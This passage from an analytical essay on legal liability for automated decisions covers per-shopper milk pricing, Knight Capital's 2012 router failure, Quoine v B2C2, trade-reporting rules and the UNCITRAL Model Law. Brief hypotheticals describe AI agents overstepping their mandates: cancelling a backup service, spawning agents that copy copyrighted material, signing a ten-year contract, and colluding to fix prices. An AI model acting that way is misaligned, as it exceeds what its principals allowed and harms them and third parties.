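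Others look for evidence that could substitute for a state of mind. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes treating a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that courts weigh a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional. Both proposals trace responsibility to people without making the AI a legal person.

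### No discount for automating

These proposals have much in their favour. If a hospital had to pay for its surgeons' mistakes but not for its robots', it could cut its legal bills by buying a robot, even one that injured more patients. Ayres and Balkin's principle is that people should not get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

Judges also have long experience of applying the standards, and can decide whether a surgeon was careless or a driver was going too fast without understanding a neural network. Victims also know whom to sue. A patient, for example, can claim from the hospital without finding out which engineer or update caused the malfunction.

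Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, explains why victims may be unable to win an ordinary negligence claim. They must show that somebody took an unreasonable and foreseeable risk, which may be impossible if nobody could have predicted what the machine did. Strict liability, which requires no fault, applies to exceptionally dangerous activities such as using explosives or keeping wild animals. It is hard to put a self-driving car in that category, since it may be safer than the driver it replaces. Huberman would therefore hold whoever deploys the machine liable for its wrongs, as employers are liable for the wrongs of their employees.

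The comparison can also be reversed. Huberman notes that the legal scholar Ryan Abbott would hold people to the standard of a "reasonable robot" where machines are safer. A human driver could then be at fault for a crash that no human would have avoided.

### Choosing someone to compare with

Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, describes how early legal debate about AI focused on the "substitution effect", as when an automated car replaces a driver or an algorithm replaces a judge. In those cases, the machine can be compared with the person it replaced. When no person used to make the decision, someone has to choose the human comparison.

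This question is sometimes easy to answer, because a person could have made the decision even though none ever did. A human assistant asked to cut a firm's software bill could have cancelled the backup service, as the office manager's AI agent did. A sensible assistant would have checked with the manager first, and the firm would have been accountable if the assistant hadn't. Mukherjee and Chang give a similar example. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material, which the user never asked for. A human research assistant could have hired freelancers to do the same.

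The shop's milk prices are a harder case because no person could have done the software's job, and there are at least three possible baselines for its decision to charge one shopper $3.20 and a neighbour $2.90.

One possible baseline is that nobody would have made a decision about this shopper. The shopper would have paid the shelf price of $3.00, and so has lost 20 cents, while the neighbour has gained 10. Nobody's job was to choose a price for this shopper, so nobody meets the ownership test. The 20-cent loss is also partly a guess, because if costs have risen since the software arrived, the shop might by now have been charging everybody $3.10, and the shopper would have lost only 10 cents.

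Another is the manager who set the old price, who is easy to identify and can be asked to answer for the system that replaced it. But $3.20 is an ordinary price by the standards of the manager's old job. The manager could have charged everyone that much on any Monday, after considering costs and rival shops' prices. Those standards don't cover charging two shoppers differently, because the manager set one price for everyone.

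The third is an imaginary clerk who knows everything the software knows about each shopper and can quote prices just as fast. Suppose the clerk charges this shopper more because they have no car and can't easily reach another shop. Many people would call that taking advantage, even where it is legal, and would expect the clerk to justify it. The shop would have to answer for the clerk's behaviour.

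| Comparison | Who answers | How $3.20 looks | What the shopper could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decision about this shopper | Nobody in particular | 20 cents more than the shelf price | At most the difference |
| The manager who set the old price | The manager | An ordinary price for milk | An explanation of the shop's general pricing |
| A clerk with the software's speed and knowledge | The shop, as the clerk's employer | Possibly unfair, depending on the reason | The reason for this particular price |

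It also matters how much the clerk knows. An ordinary clerk, serving one person at a time, might never notice that people from a poor neighbourhood were paying more on average. A clerk who remembered all 50,000 of the day's shoppers could notice the same day. The test that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest would give the clerk the software's information and abilities, but it doesn't settle whether a reasonable clerk would have looked for the pattern. Drivers have a highway code and a driving test, but nobody has ever trained or examined people to set 100 million prices a day. In *Quoine v B2C2*, judges in Singapore disagreed about a similar question, what a hypothetical trader would have known.

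The switch to comparable technology in finding 19 doesn't solve the problem either. It applies once machines do better than people, but there is no human record for the pricing software to beat. If a court compared the shop's software with other shops' software anyway, and all of it charged people without cars more, the court would find nothing unusual.

The clerk is probably the best of the three comparisons for judging whether the $3.20 was fair, because it is the only one that involves treating shoppers differently. For the surgeon and the driver, the comparison supplies the standard, but people can't work out what a reasonable clerk would do by studying real clerks. They first have to decide how a shop should treat its customers, and then imagine a clerk who behaves that way.

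### The same comparison in the definition of a gap

The usual definition of a responsibility gap also depends on the comparison we choose. In Himmelreich's version, there is a gap only if a human would have been responsible for doing what the machine did. If we compare the machine's decision with no decision at all, no human would have been responsible, and the $3.20 price is closer to a misfortune than a wrong. If we compare it with the manager's decision, $3.20 is an ordinary price that nobody deserves blame for, so there is no gap in blame. If we compare it with the decision of a clerk who exploits a shopper's lack of a car, a human would have deserved blame, so there is a gap unless someone at the shop deserves blame for the machine's price.

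Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the shop and still disagree about whether it has a responsibility gap, if they imagine different people setting its prices. The choice of imagined person matters more for blame than for explanation. We can establish, without imagining a clerk, that a shopper wants a reason for the price and that nobody at the shop can give one. Whether the shop owes the shopper that reason is still a moral question about how shops should treat people, but the answer doesn't depend on who used to set the prices.

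### Objections to functional equivalence

Andrea Bertolini, a law professor who has advised the European Parliament, thinks lawmakers should move beyond the comparison with humans. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2020) argues that functional equivalence should not lead them to copy rules developed for older situations. Bertolini would instead place liability on whoever can best control and manage a risk, whether or not they were at fault, so that victims have one party to sue. He also denies that the law has a responsibility gap, because existing rules can always, in theory, identify a person who might be responsible, even if suing them is slow and expensive. A later study with the same main title (Bertolini, 2025) recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, again with a single responsible operator.

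This approach doesn't need a human predecessor, which is an advantage for unowned decisions, but it does need a harm. A patient with a severed nerve has clearly been harmed, while a shopper who pays $3.20 has been harmed only if the price should have been lower, and deciding that requires a baseline again. The expert group also notes that strict liability typically covers injuries and property damage but not purely financial losses, so the shopper would probably get nothing under typical rules.

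Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, object that the 2019 report covers technologies with too little in common, since a robot vacuum cleaner and a medical expert system may both be autonomous but raise very different concerns. They also criticise the report for not clearly separating high-risk machines, which would carry strict liability, from the rest. Functional equivalence can partly answer the first objection because the comparison changes with the job, so the rules for surgeons apply to a surgical robot and those for couriers to a delivery robot. When software does a new job, however, there are no such rules to apply.

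Another complaint is that treating AI agents as actors hides the people behind them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users would remain accountable, and would also have a duty to make sure their agents follow the law.

Ayres and Balkin themselves reject the human comparison in some cases, such as when someone asks a chatbot to list a person's crimes and it invents several. Under the law, a journalist should check sources before publishing, but they argue that language models don't work that way and are more like badly designed products, so courts should ask whether the developers chose their training data, filters and tests with reasonable care. The contrast with journalists is weaker than it was in 2024, since chatbots now often search for sources before they answer. Judging the design still makes sense for the milk prices, because a court can ask whether the shop checked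 who was paying more and set reasonable limits, without having to imagine what a clerk would have done.

Scale is a further problem. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or on a large scale. A clerk who overcharges one shopper by 20 cents has done little harm. Software that does the same to 50,000 shoppers a day takes $10,000 from them, though few of them would bother to complain. If a court judged each quote separately, as it would judge the clerk's, it might excuse them all. The paper suggests that the law may need to change. A court could also treat the day's quotes as a single pricing policy, which somebody at the shop chose.

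## Knight Capital, 2012: four million trades that no trader ordered

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital spent 45 minutes making share trades that nobody at the firm had decided to make. Knight lost more than $460 million. The program did not learn from experience, and an engineer could have read every line of it, so Matthias's argument about learning machines doesn't apply. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, still had to work out what Knight had done wrong.

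### How 212 orders became four million trades

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to a router called SMARS. The router received a customer's "parent" order, such as one to buy 10,000 shares, and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill it. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was filled. Knight did not test Power Peg after the change.

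The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote code for it that was meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code in stages on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

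At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to start emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for 212 parent orders from customers after those orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not send that information to the router. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second and nearly 19,000 for each parent order.

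Senior staff could see shares piling up in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started Power Peg on those as well.

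By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some other investors got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise.

### Looking for the trader

As with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, several people contributed to these trades but nobody decided to make them. The customers placed 212 ordinary orders. The staff who left Power Peg in place, moved its counter and missed a server were making choices or mistakes about software, not about which shares to buy. The engineers who removed the good code were trying to stop the trading.

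One could instead compare the router with a human broker, since brokers split large orders into smaller ones long before routers did. A broker who kept buying after filling a customer's order would have been careless, and the firm would have had to answer for it. This comparison is enough to show that the first surplus trade was wrong. It is less helpful with the next four million, because no broker could have made them. A person who buys too much soon gets tired, or a colleague notices. At 1,500 trades a second, the important question was whether anything would stop the router automatically, and firms never had to consider that when people did the work.

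### What the SEC punished

The SEC did not look for the author of each order. It charged Knight mainly under the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Such a broker must:

- have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, and orders that would exceed limits set in advance on credit or capital;
- keep a written description of the controls;
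- review them at least once a year; and
- have its chief executive certify every year that they comply with the rule.

Knight fell short on all four. It had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no limit on the whole firm's exposure that would automatically stop new orders. When Knight first reviewed its controls, it mostly listed the ones it already had and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

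Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market reopened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

The SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before the trades, so it was in breach on hundreds of days when the router worked properly. The rule concerns the risk a broker creates by connecting its systems to the market. The broker controls that risk even when it does not control a particular trade. Its duty is therefore the same whether a person types the orders, a program does work a broker used to do, or a program makes trades that nobody has thought of.

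Applying the words "reasonably designed" still requires a standard, and some of Knight's own departments came close to supplying one. Other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had a system that automatically shut down some strategies when their losses passed a limit. The SEC also pointed out that a simple double-check could have found the missed server.

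A rule about controls is easiest to apply when people agree on what the controls should prevent. Everyone agrees that a router should stop buying once it has filled an order. A similar rule for the shop would first have to set how far the price of milk may differ between two shoppers, and people disagree about that.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described this as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. It probably gave Knight little extra reason to prevent another failure, since a broker already bears the loss when its router buys shares the broker doesn't want. A penalty would matter more for a shop whose software overcharges customers, because the shop keeps the extra money.

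The SEC also found that Knight had "willfully" broken the rules on short selling, the sale of shares that the seller does not own. A broker must mark such orders and, before selling, have good reason to think it can borrow the shares. Knight did neither for the router's short sales. Nobody at Knight had chosen to place the orders, but in American securities law "willfully" means only that whoever has the duty knows what they are doing, even if they don't know that they are breaking a rule. Knight knew that it was running a router, and the SEC did not have to show that anyone knew about a particular short sale. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to judge companies by objective standards would have much the same effect.

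### The people missing from the order

The SEC brought this case against the firm alone, and its order does not name the technician, the engineers or the people who received the emails. A good argument for this is that missing one server out of eight is an ordinary slip, and disciplining the technician won't fix the problem at the firm that let such a slip cost it $460 million.

But nobody at Knight had the job of reviewing the installation or reading the emails, and staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this a gap in active responsibility. A fine gives the firm a reason to assign such duties, but it does not settle who should have had them in 2012.

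The market access rule did make one person accountable in advance, by requiring the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with it. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive instead signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" for complying. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error which the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight was complying.

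A better-worded certificate would not have fixed the router. The chief executive would have certified something false, relying on reviews that had never covered the possibility of a fault in SMARS. Knight's certificate suggests that signing for a machine in advance, as Champagne and Tonkens propose, does little to prevent harm unless the signer must also find out how the machine might fail.

### An algorithm's name on the form

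European law requires investment firms to report their trades to a regulator, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) sets out what each report must contain. Article 8 requires firms to identify, in field 57, the person or computer algorithm that decided to buy or sell the instrument. This applies only when a firm trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money, because otherwise the client decides. Article 9 requires firms to identify, in field 59, the person or algorithm that made the decisions about execution, such as which exchange to use. The regulation's stated reason is that both people and algorithms "may be responsible for market abuse".

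The firm can enter either a person or an algorithm in the same box. For a person, it gives a country code and a national identity number or, if there is none, a string made from the person's date of birth and name. A regulator could use this to find the trader even after they had left the firm. For an algorithm, the firm makes up an identifier, which must be unique to that set of code or trading strategy and used consistently. Only the firm's records show what the identifier refers to.

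When several people make an investment decision, the regulation also requires the firm to name the one who takes primary responsibility, using criteria it has set in advance. For execution, the firm may have to choose between a person and an algorithm in the same way. If a trader decides to sell 50,000 shares by noon and leaves a program to choose the exchanges and the timing, the firm enters the trader in field 57. If its criteria make the program primarily responsible for execution, the firm enters only the program's code in field 59.

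Firms also use each other's algorithms. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, explained in *Transaction reporting* (2020) that a firm using another firm's algorithm must identify the person or algorithm within its own firm that is primarily responsible for that use, even if the supplier is outside the reporting rules. Because the firm may identify an algorithm, a program at one firm could select a program at another without either firm naming a person in field 59.

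If Knight had been subject to these rules, it would presumably have put the router's code in field 59 over 4 million times. Field 57 would have been harder to complete. The surplus shares were Knight's own, so it could not have attributed the investment decision to a customer, but nobody at Knight had made that decision either. The code in field 59 might also have been wrong, because Knight thought all eight servers were running the new software and would probably have reported the eighth server's trades under that software's code.

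A trading algorithm can't explain a decision or face consequences for it, so naming one does not identify anyone who can answer for its trades. The code that identifies an algorithm does let a regulator pick out its trades from millions of others and ask the firm about them, but only the firm has a record of who was running it.

### What the reviews of the reporting rules proposed

ESMA consulted on changes to the reporting rules in October 2024. Its *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025) proposed no changes, because the agency had decided to review several overlapping sets of reporting rules together and reduce their cost. Only one of the amendments to existing fields in the consultation concerned field 57 or 59. It would have written into field 59 a code for cases where a client, or someone else outside the firm, had decided how to carry out the trade. No respondent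 commented on it. None of the listed amendments would have required firms to name a person alongside an algorithm.

The wider review ended with ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence* (2026), which recommends a single system in which firms report each trade once. It leaves the contents of the new reports to be decided later. In the meantime, ESMA has listed some optional fields that regulators should treat as low priority, and fields 57 and 59 are not among them. The law firm Linklaters says the new system could be in place by the second half of 2031, so the current labels may last several more years.

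Britain kept the EU's reporting rules when it left and is now rewriting them. The Financial Conduct Authority's final rules, set out in *PS26/15*, are due to take effect in April 2028. They change how exchanges and other trading venues report trades for firms outside the reporting regime. The venue must still identify an algorithm that made the decision, but if a person made it, the venue will enter only a general code meaning "a natural person". The FCA reasoned that demands for personal data may discourage foreign firms from trading in Britain, and that venues often get the data wrong because they don't supervise the people concerned.

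In an earlier consultation, the FCA also proposed that firms relying on another firm to report their trades should no longer have to tell it which person or algorithm was responsible, since many regard that information as highly sensitive. In both cases the FCA would ask for the information when it needed it. This protects traders' privacy, but a name recorded at the time of a trade is better evidence than one supplied after something has gone wrong.

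### A senior manager for the algorithms

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and the largest investment firms, also expects a firm to identify the senior manager responsible for its algorithmic trading. It set out this expectation in a 2018 supervisory statement, SS5/18. Under the wider rules for senior managers, each one has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

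The firm can create this role when it starts using algorithms, so it doesn't matter whether a person ever did the same work. At Knight, a manager in this role could not have avoided questions by saying they had ordered none of the trades. The regulator could have asked why nobody checked the eighth server, why 97 emails went unread, and why the $2 million limit did not stop anything. The manager would have had to find out and explain, even if they had never seen the router's code.

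If the manager had insisted on second checks, tests of old code and automatic limits, and the router had still failed in a way that no reasonable precaution would have caught, the manager would probably have escaped a penalty. The regulator would still have had someone to question about the trades, but perhaps no one to blame.

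## Quoine v B2C2: a court considers what a human trader would have known

One night in April 2017, software on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange sold ether, a digital currency, for about 250 times its market price in bitcoin, and nobody knew until the next morning. The exchange cancelled the sales, and the seller sued. Under the law of mistake, the result depended on what the seller had known at the time. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract.

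### Thirteen trades

Quoine ran the exchange and was also its main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can trade. Its Quoter Program read prices on other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's orders. On 13 April, Quoine changed the passwords for several important systems but forgot to update the Quoter Program to match. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to exchange ether for bitcoin. The setting that would have produced an error message was switched off.

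Over the next six days, trading used up the existing orders. Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software continually calculated what the ether would cost at the prices on offer, to check whether they could repay it. With few sellers left, the cost was so high that the software treated both customers as unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

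B2C2, another trading firm, used software that normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of the software. He knew the exchange might run out of orders, and the software needed some number to start from, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. On 19 April the software used the fallback price, and the exchange's software bought from B2C2 because nobody was offering ether for less. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Pulsar's purchases alone cost around 3,000 bitcoin. Pulsar owned about 13.5, but Quoine had not programmed the exchange to check whether it had enough.

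At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because the exchange's terms said a filled order was irreversible. Quoine replied that a risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine had not given customers enough notice of the statement to make it part of their contract. Quoine's remaining argument was that the two customers had bought the ether by mistake.

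### Why somebody has to know about the mistake

People must usually keep to a contract even if they misunderstood something when they made it. Otherwise, anyone who regretted a purchase could claim to have been confused, and no seller could rely on a sale. The law of unilateral mistake makes an exception when one side is mistaken and the other side knows it. In an earlier Singapore case, an online shop accidentally priced a $3,854 printer at $66, and a group of buyers ordered hundreds of them. The shop did not have to supply the printers, because the buyers knew when they ordered that the price was a mistake.

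Singapore law has two versions of this exception. Under the common law, the contract is void if the other side actually knew about the mistake or deliberately ignored the signs of it. Under equity, a body of rules that judges developed to prevent unjust results, a court can set the contract aside if the other side behaved unconscionably and a reasonable person in its position would have known about the mistake.

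Under the common law, the mistake must also be about the terms of the contract. In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats that he thought were old, but they were new. If he had simply misjudged the oats, he had to pay for them, even if the farmer had noticed his error. He could refuse only if he thought the farmer was promising him old oats and the farmer knew he thought so.

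These rules assume that people on both sides know things as they make the contract. When the 13 contracts formed, nobody at B2C2 knew that the firm was selling anything.

### The programmer's knowledge

Four of the judges, led by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, so it always produced the same output from the same input. It could only do what Boonen had programmed it to do, so the majority worked backwards from the trades to his reasons for writing it that way. The trial judge had reached the same view by comparing the software with a kitchen blender. A cook knows what the blender is doing while it runs, but the person responsible for how trading software behaves did their work long before the trade.

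The legal scholars Low and Mik had objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority answered that the programmer need not foresee the particular mistake, only the kind of mistake. They also extended the period in which the programmer's knowledge counts beyond the time of programming, until the contract forms. If Boonen had heard on 18 April that the exchange was failing and had left his software running to profit from it, B2C2 could not have relied on his innocence at the time he wrote the code.

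Quoine therefore had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and that he meant to take advantage of such a buyer. The evidence did not support this. Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He first set it at "a very high number", then lowered it to 50 and finally to 10. He had not thought about customers with borrowed ether, and he learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. The trial judge called his choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. The email about a database breakdown did not help Quoine, because B2C2 sent it after the contracts had formed.

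The majority also held that there was no mistake about the terms. Both programs had worked as their programmers intended, and the customers' error was assuming that the exchange would not fail. That holding was enough to defeat the common-law argument, so Boonen's knowledge mattered mainly to the argument in equity.

One advantage of the majority's approach is that it identifies a real person and his reasons. Boonen had to explain the number 10 to a court that could question him and rule against his company, which is close to what Bovens means by accountability. But the test is very hard to meet. If a programmer can imagine one honest reason to pay the fallback price, it is no longer true that only a mistaken buyer would accept it. A programmer who hardly thinks about the matter is also better off than one who works out that only a broken exchange would supply a buyer. The words "should have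 known" help only a little, because Quoine also had to prove an intention to exploit the mistake.

### The imaginary trading floor

Quoine had instead asked the court to imagine B2C2 and the two customers meeting on a trading floor just before the trades, with all the information then available. They would obviously not have agreed on a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether.

The majority called this "wholly artificial". The parties had not met on a trading floor and had not intended to. They had chosen to let programs make their contracts, knowing that they would not find out in advance whether a contract would form or on what terms. They could have bargained for a right to review trades, but had not. If a court imagined a meeting between them, it would be giving them a final chance to review the deal, when they had agreed to trade without one.

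This reasoning suits B2C2, which wrote its own software and traded on many exchanges. It is less convincing for Pulsar, which had accepted Quoine's standard terms and did not write the program that bought the ether. Pulsar could perhaps have used another exchange, but it is hard to argue that it chose to pay whatever price a faulty system produced.

### Mance's reasonable trader

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that there had been no mistake about the terms, so he relied on equity. In his view, the court should ask whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have concluded that the trades resulted from a serious error. The answer is the same whether we imagine the trader learning of the circumstances beforehand, at the time or the next morning.

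Mance replied that the majority's test was the artificial one. If a human trader quotes a price per pound when they mean a price per piece, a court considers the state of the market to decide whether the other side must have noticed. Under the majority's test, the court instead considers what a programmer thought months earlier about every trade that might take place at a certain price. This leaves out the best evidence of a mistake, the state of the market that night. Boonen had said that the fallback price was for very unusual market conditions, but on 19 April the exchange was broken and there were no such conditions in the market.

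Mance also pointed out that the law often judges people by what a reasonable person would have understood. He didn't think using a computer should change this. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not agree to accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

B2C2 had done nothing wrong in making the trades, so Mance had to explain why it would be wrong to keep the bitcoin. He recalled an English case in which a man bought a car with a valuable personalised number plate that the seller had accidentally left on it. The buyer knew he had not paid for the plate and could easily have returned it. Mance had held that the buyer owed the seller the plate's value. Likewise, he thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it recognised as an error when it first saw it.

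### Milk at $750

Mance seems to be right about which test is more artificial, at least in this case. The majority's objection applies to Quoine's version, where the court must guess what people would have agreed. Mance's version requires only that a person would have recognised an error, and the court doesn't have to guess about that because B2C2 recognised the error by 6:15 the next morning.

The majority has a better argument about risk. Quoine could have prevented the loss by keeping its error messages on, limiting the prices at which its software would trade, or putting a proper cancellation clause in its terms, as it did later that year. If the trades stand, exchanges have a strong reason to take these precautions. Mance replied that the same thing could happen without anyone being at fault, for instance if a mouse ate through a cable, and that Quoine's carelessness did not justify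 a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars for B2C2.

Undoing automated trades can also affect other people. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoin. Mance would have protected anyone who had bought it in good faith, and nobody argued that these sales prevented cancellation. But if programs resell things within seconds, it may often be too late by morning for a court to reverse everything.

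Mance's test works here because a human trader is easy to imagine. People have traded currencies for centuries, other exchanges were quoting a price that night, and 250 times that price is absurd. Like the standard-of-conduct test, Mance's test depends on people already knowing what a proper decision looks like. If the shop's software charged somebody $750 for milk, 250 times the old price, any shopper or manager would see that something had gone wrong. Nobody would see an error in a price of $3.20. The software may have raised the price because the shopper has no car, but a reasonable person could know this and still not call it a mistake, since the software was doing what the shop installed it to do.

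Even in trading, the test would have been less useful at Knight Capital. Many of the router's four million trades probably looked ordinary individually, so a reasonable trader would have had to see the whole stream to recognize the error.

### When nobody chose the number

The majority based its reasoning on the programs being deterministic. The trial judge had said that the law would have to develop further, particularly for an artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

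The test of the programmer's knowledge worked in *Quoine* because Boonen had picked the number 10 himself and could say why. Determinism alone would not have been enough. A pricing model that has finished learning can also be deterministic, if it always quotes the same price for the same shopper in the same circumstances, but no programmer chose that price, so asking the programmer about it would achieve little. The majority's fuller description of B2C2's software covers this difference, because it adds that the software could not develop its own responses to changing conditions.

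The lawyers Yeo and Farmer, whom the court quoted, suggested that a programmer's state of mind could still count at the time of a later mistake, provided the code had not changed in a way inconsistent with it. A program that keeps learning may not meet this condition. Its programmer might have intended it to follow the market, but after a month of new data it might do something else. Low and Mik had warned that if courts considered only knowledge at the moment of the contract, anyone who used an algorithm would be immune from the law of mistake. Considering the programmer's earlier state of mind avoids this for software like Boonen's, but the immunity could return for software that learns.

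British courts had not settled the matter by 2020 either. A UK Supreme Court judge had written in 2018 that courts know how to identify the governing mind of a company and "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots", but SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020), a legal commentary, noted that no UK court had yet had to do so for a robot. The comparison is also optimistic, because a court finds a company's governing mind by looking for the people who run it, and they may know nothing about a particular output of a learning system.

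The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, raises the same difficulty outside contract law, for offences such as perjury that depend on what a person knew. It also describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents from two competing companies fix prices without either company's knowledge. The majority's test would help little in that case if no programmer had planned or expected the collusion.

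Negligence is easier to prove in this respect, because the harm only has to be foreseeable. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures a baby while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. A court would need only to find it foreseeable that a robot moving around a home might injure a child somehow, even if this robot had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. The makers could still escape liability if they had taken every reasonable precaution. This approach suits systems whose decisions nobody can fully trace, but it provides compensation for harm caused by carelessness and does not settle whether a contract is valid.

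### A model law without a programmer

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, for countries to copy into their own law. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) acknowledges that it may be difficult to explain an AI system's actions or trace them to anyone's will. The Model Law covers both deterministic systems and those whose output nobody can predict in a particular case.

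Its drafters considered a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was that a person's intentions might show in how they designed a system and the circumstances in which they used it, which is similar to the majority's approach in *Quoine*. The drafters left the matter to judges because countries' existing laws vary so much. They also omitted any rule based on functional equivalence, and the guide notes that automated contracting does not always have a clear equivalent in dealings on paper or in person.

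Article 7 links each action of an automated system to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for doing this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if they knew nothing about it and the result was unexpected. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Attribution doesn't require a programmer who foresaw the result or a person who used to do the same work. But the guide stresses that attribution is not the same as liability, and article 7 does not require the user to explain anything.

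Article 8, which countries can leave out, deals with surprises. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, one side cannot rely on an action by the other side's system if:

- the other side could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the side that wants to rely on it knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it.

Suppose an office manager's AI agent, meant to cut the software bill, signs a ten-year contract with a supplier. Under article 7, the contract counts as the firm's. To escape it under article 8, the firm must first show that it could not reasonably have expected the agent to do this. The supplier might reply that everyone knows AI agents do surprising things, just as the robot's makers knew that it might hurt a child somehow. The firm can answer by citing the guide, which treats an action as unexpected if the firm, had it known about the action from the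 start, would not have made the contract or would have insisted on fundamentally different terms.

The firm must then show what the supplier knew. A salesperson who sees a ten-year order from a customer that has always paid monthly should probably suspect an error. But if the supplier's software accepted the order in a second, no salesperson saw it. The guide says that the supplier should have known if "a reasonable person in the same situation" would have known, but not whether that person has seen the order. If they have, article 8 works much like Mance's test. Otherwise, a supplier that leaves its sales to software may be better protected than one that employs people to read its orders.

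Few countries have had time to adopt the Model Law. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. It also reports that a new Commonwealth model law is meant to make UNCITRAL's later model laws, including the one discussed here, easier to adopt.

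## Prices set for each item and shopper: from a runaway book price to Instacart's tests

In April 2011 a bookseller on Amazon was asking $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping, for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies had recently started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the cause of the high price by checking the page day after day, as he explains in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

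Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were offering new copies, and each one's software based its price on the other's. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and needed a margin because it would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

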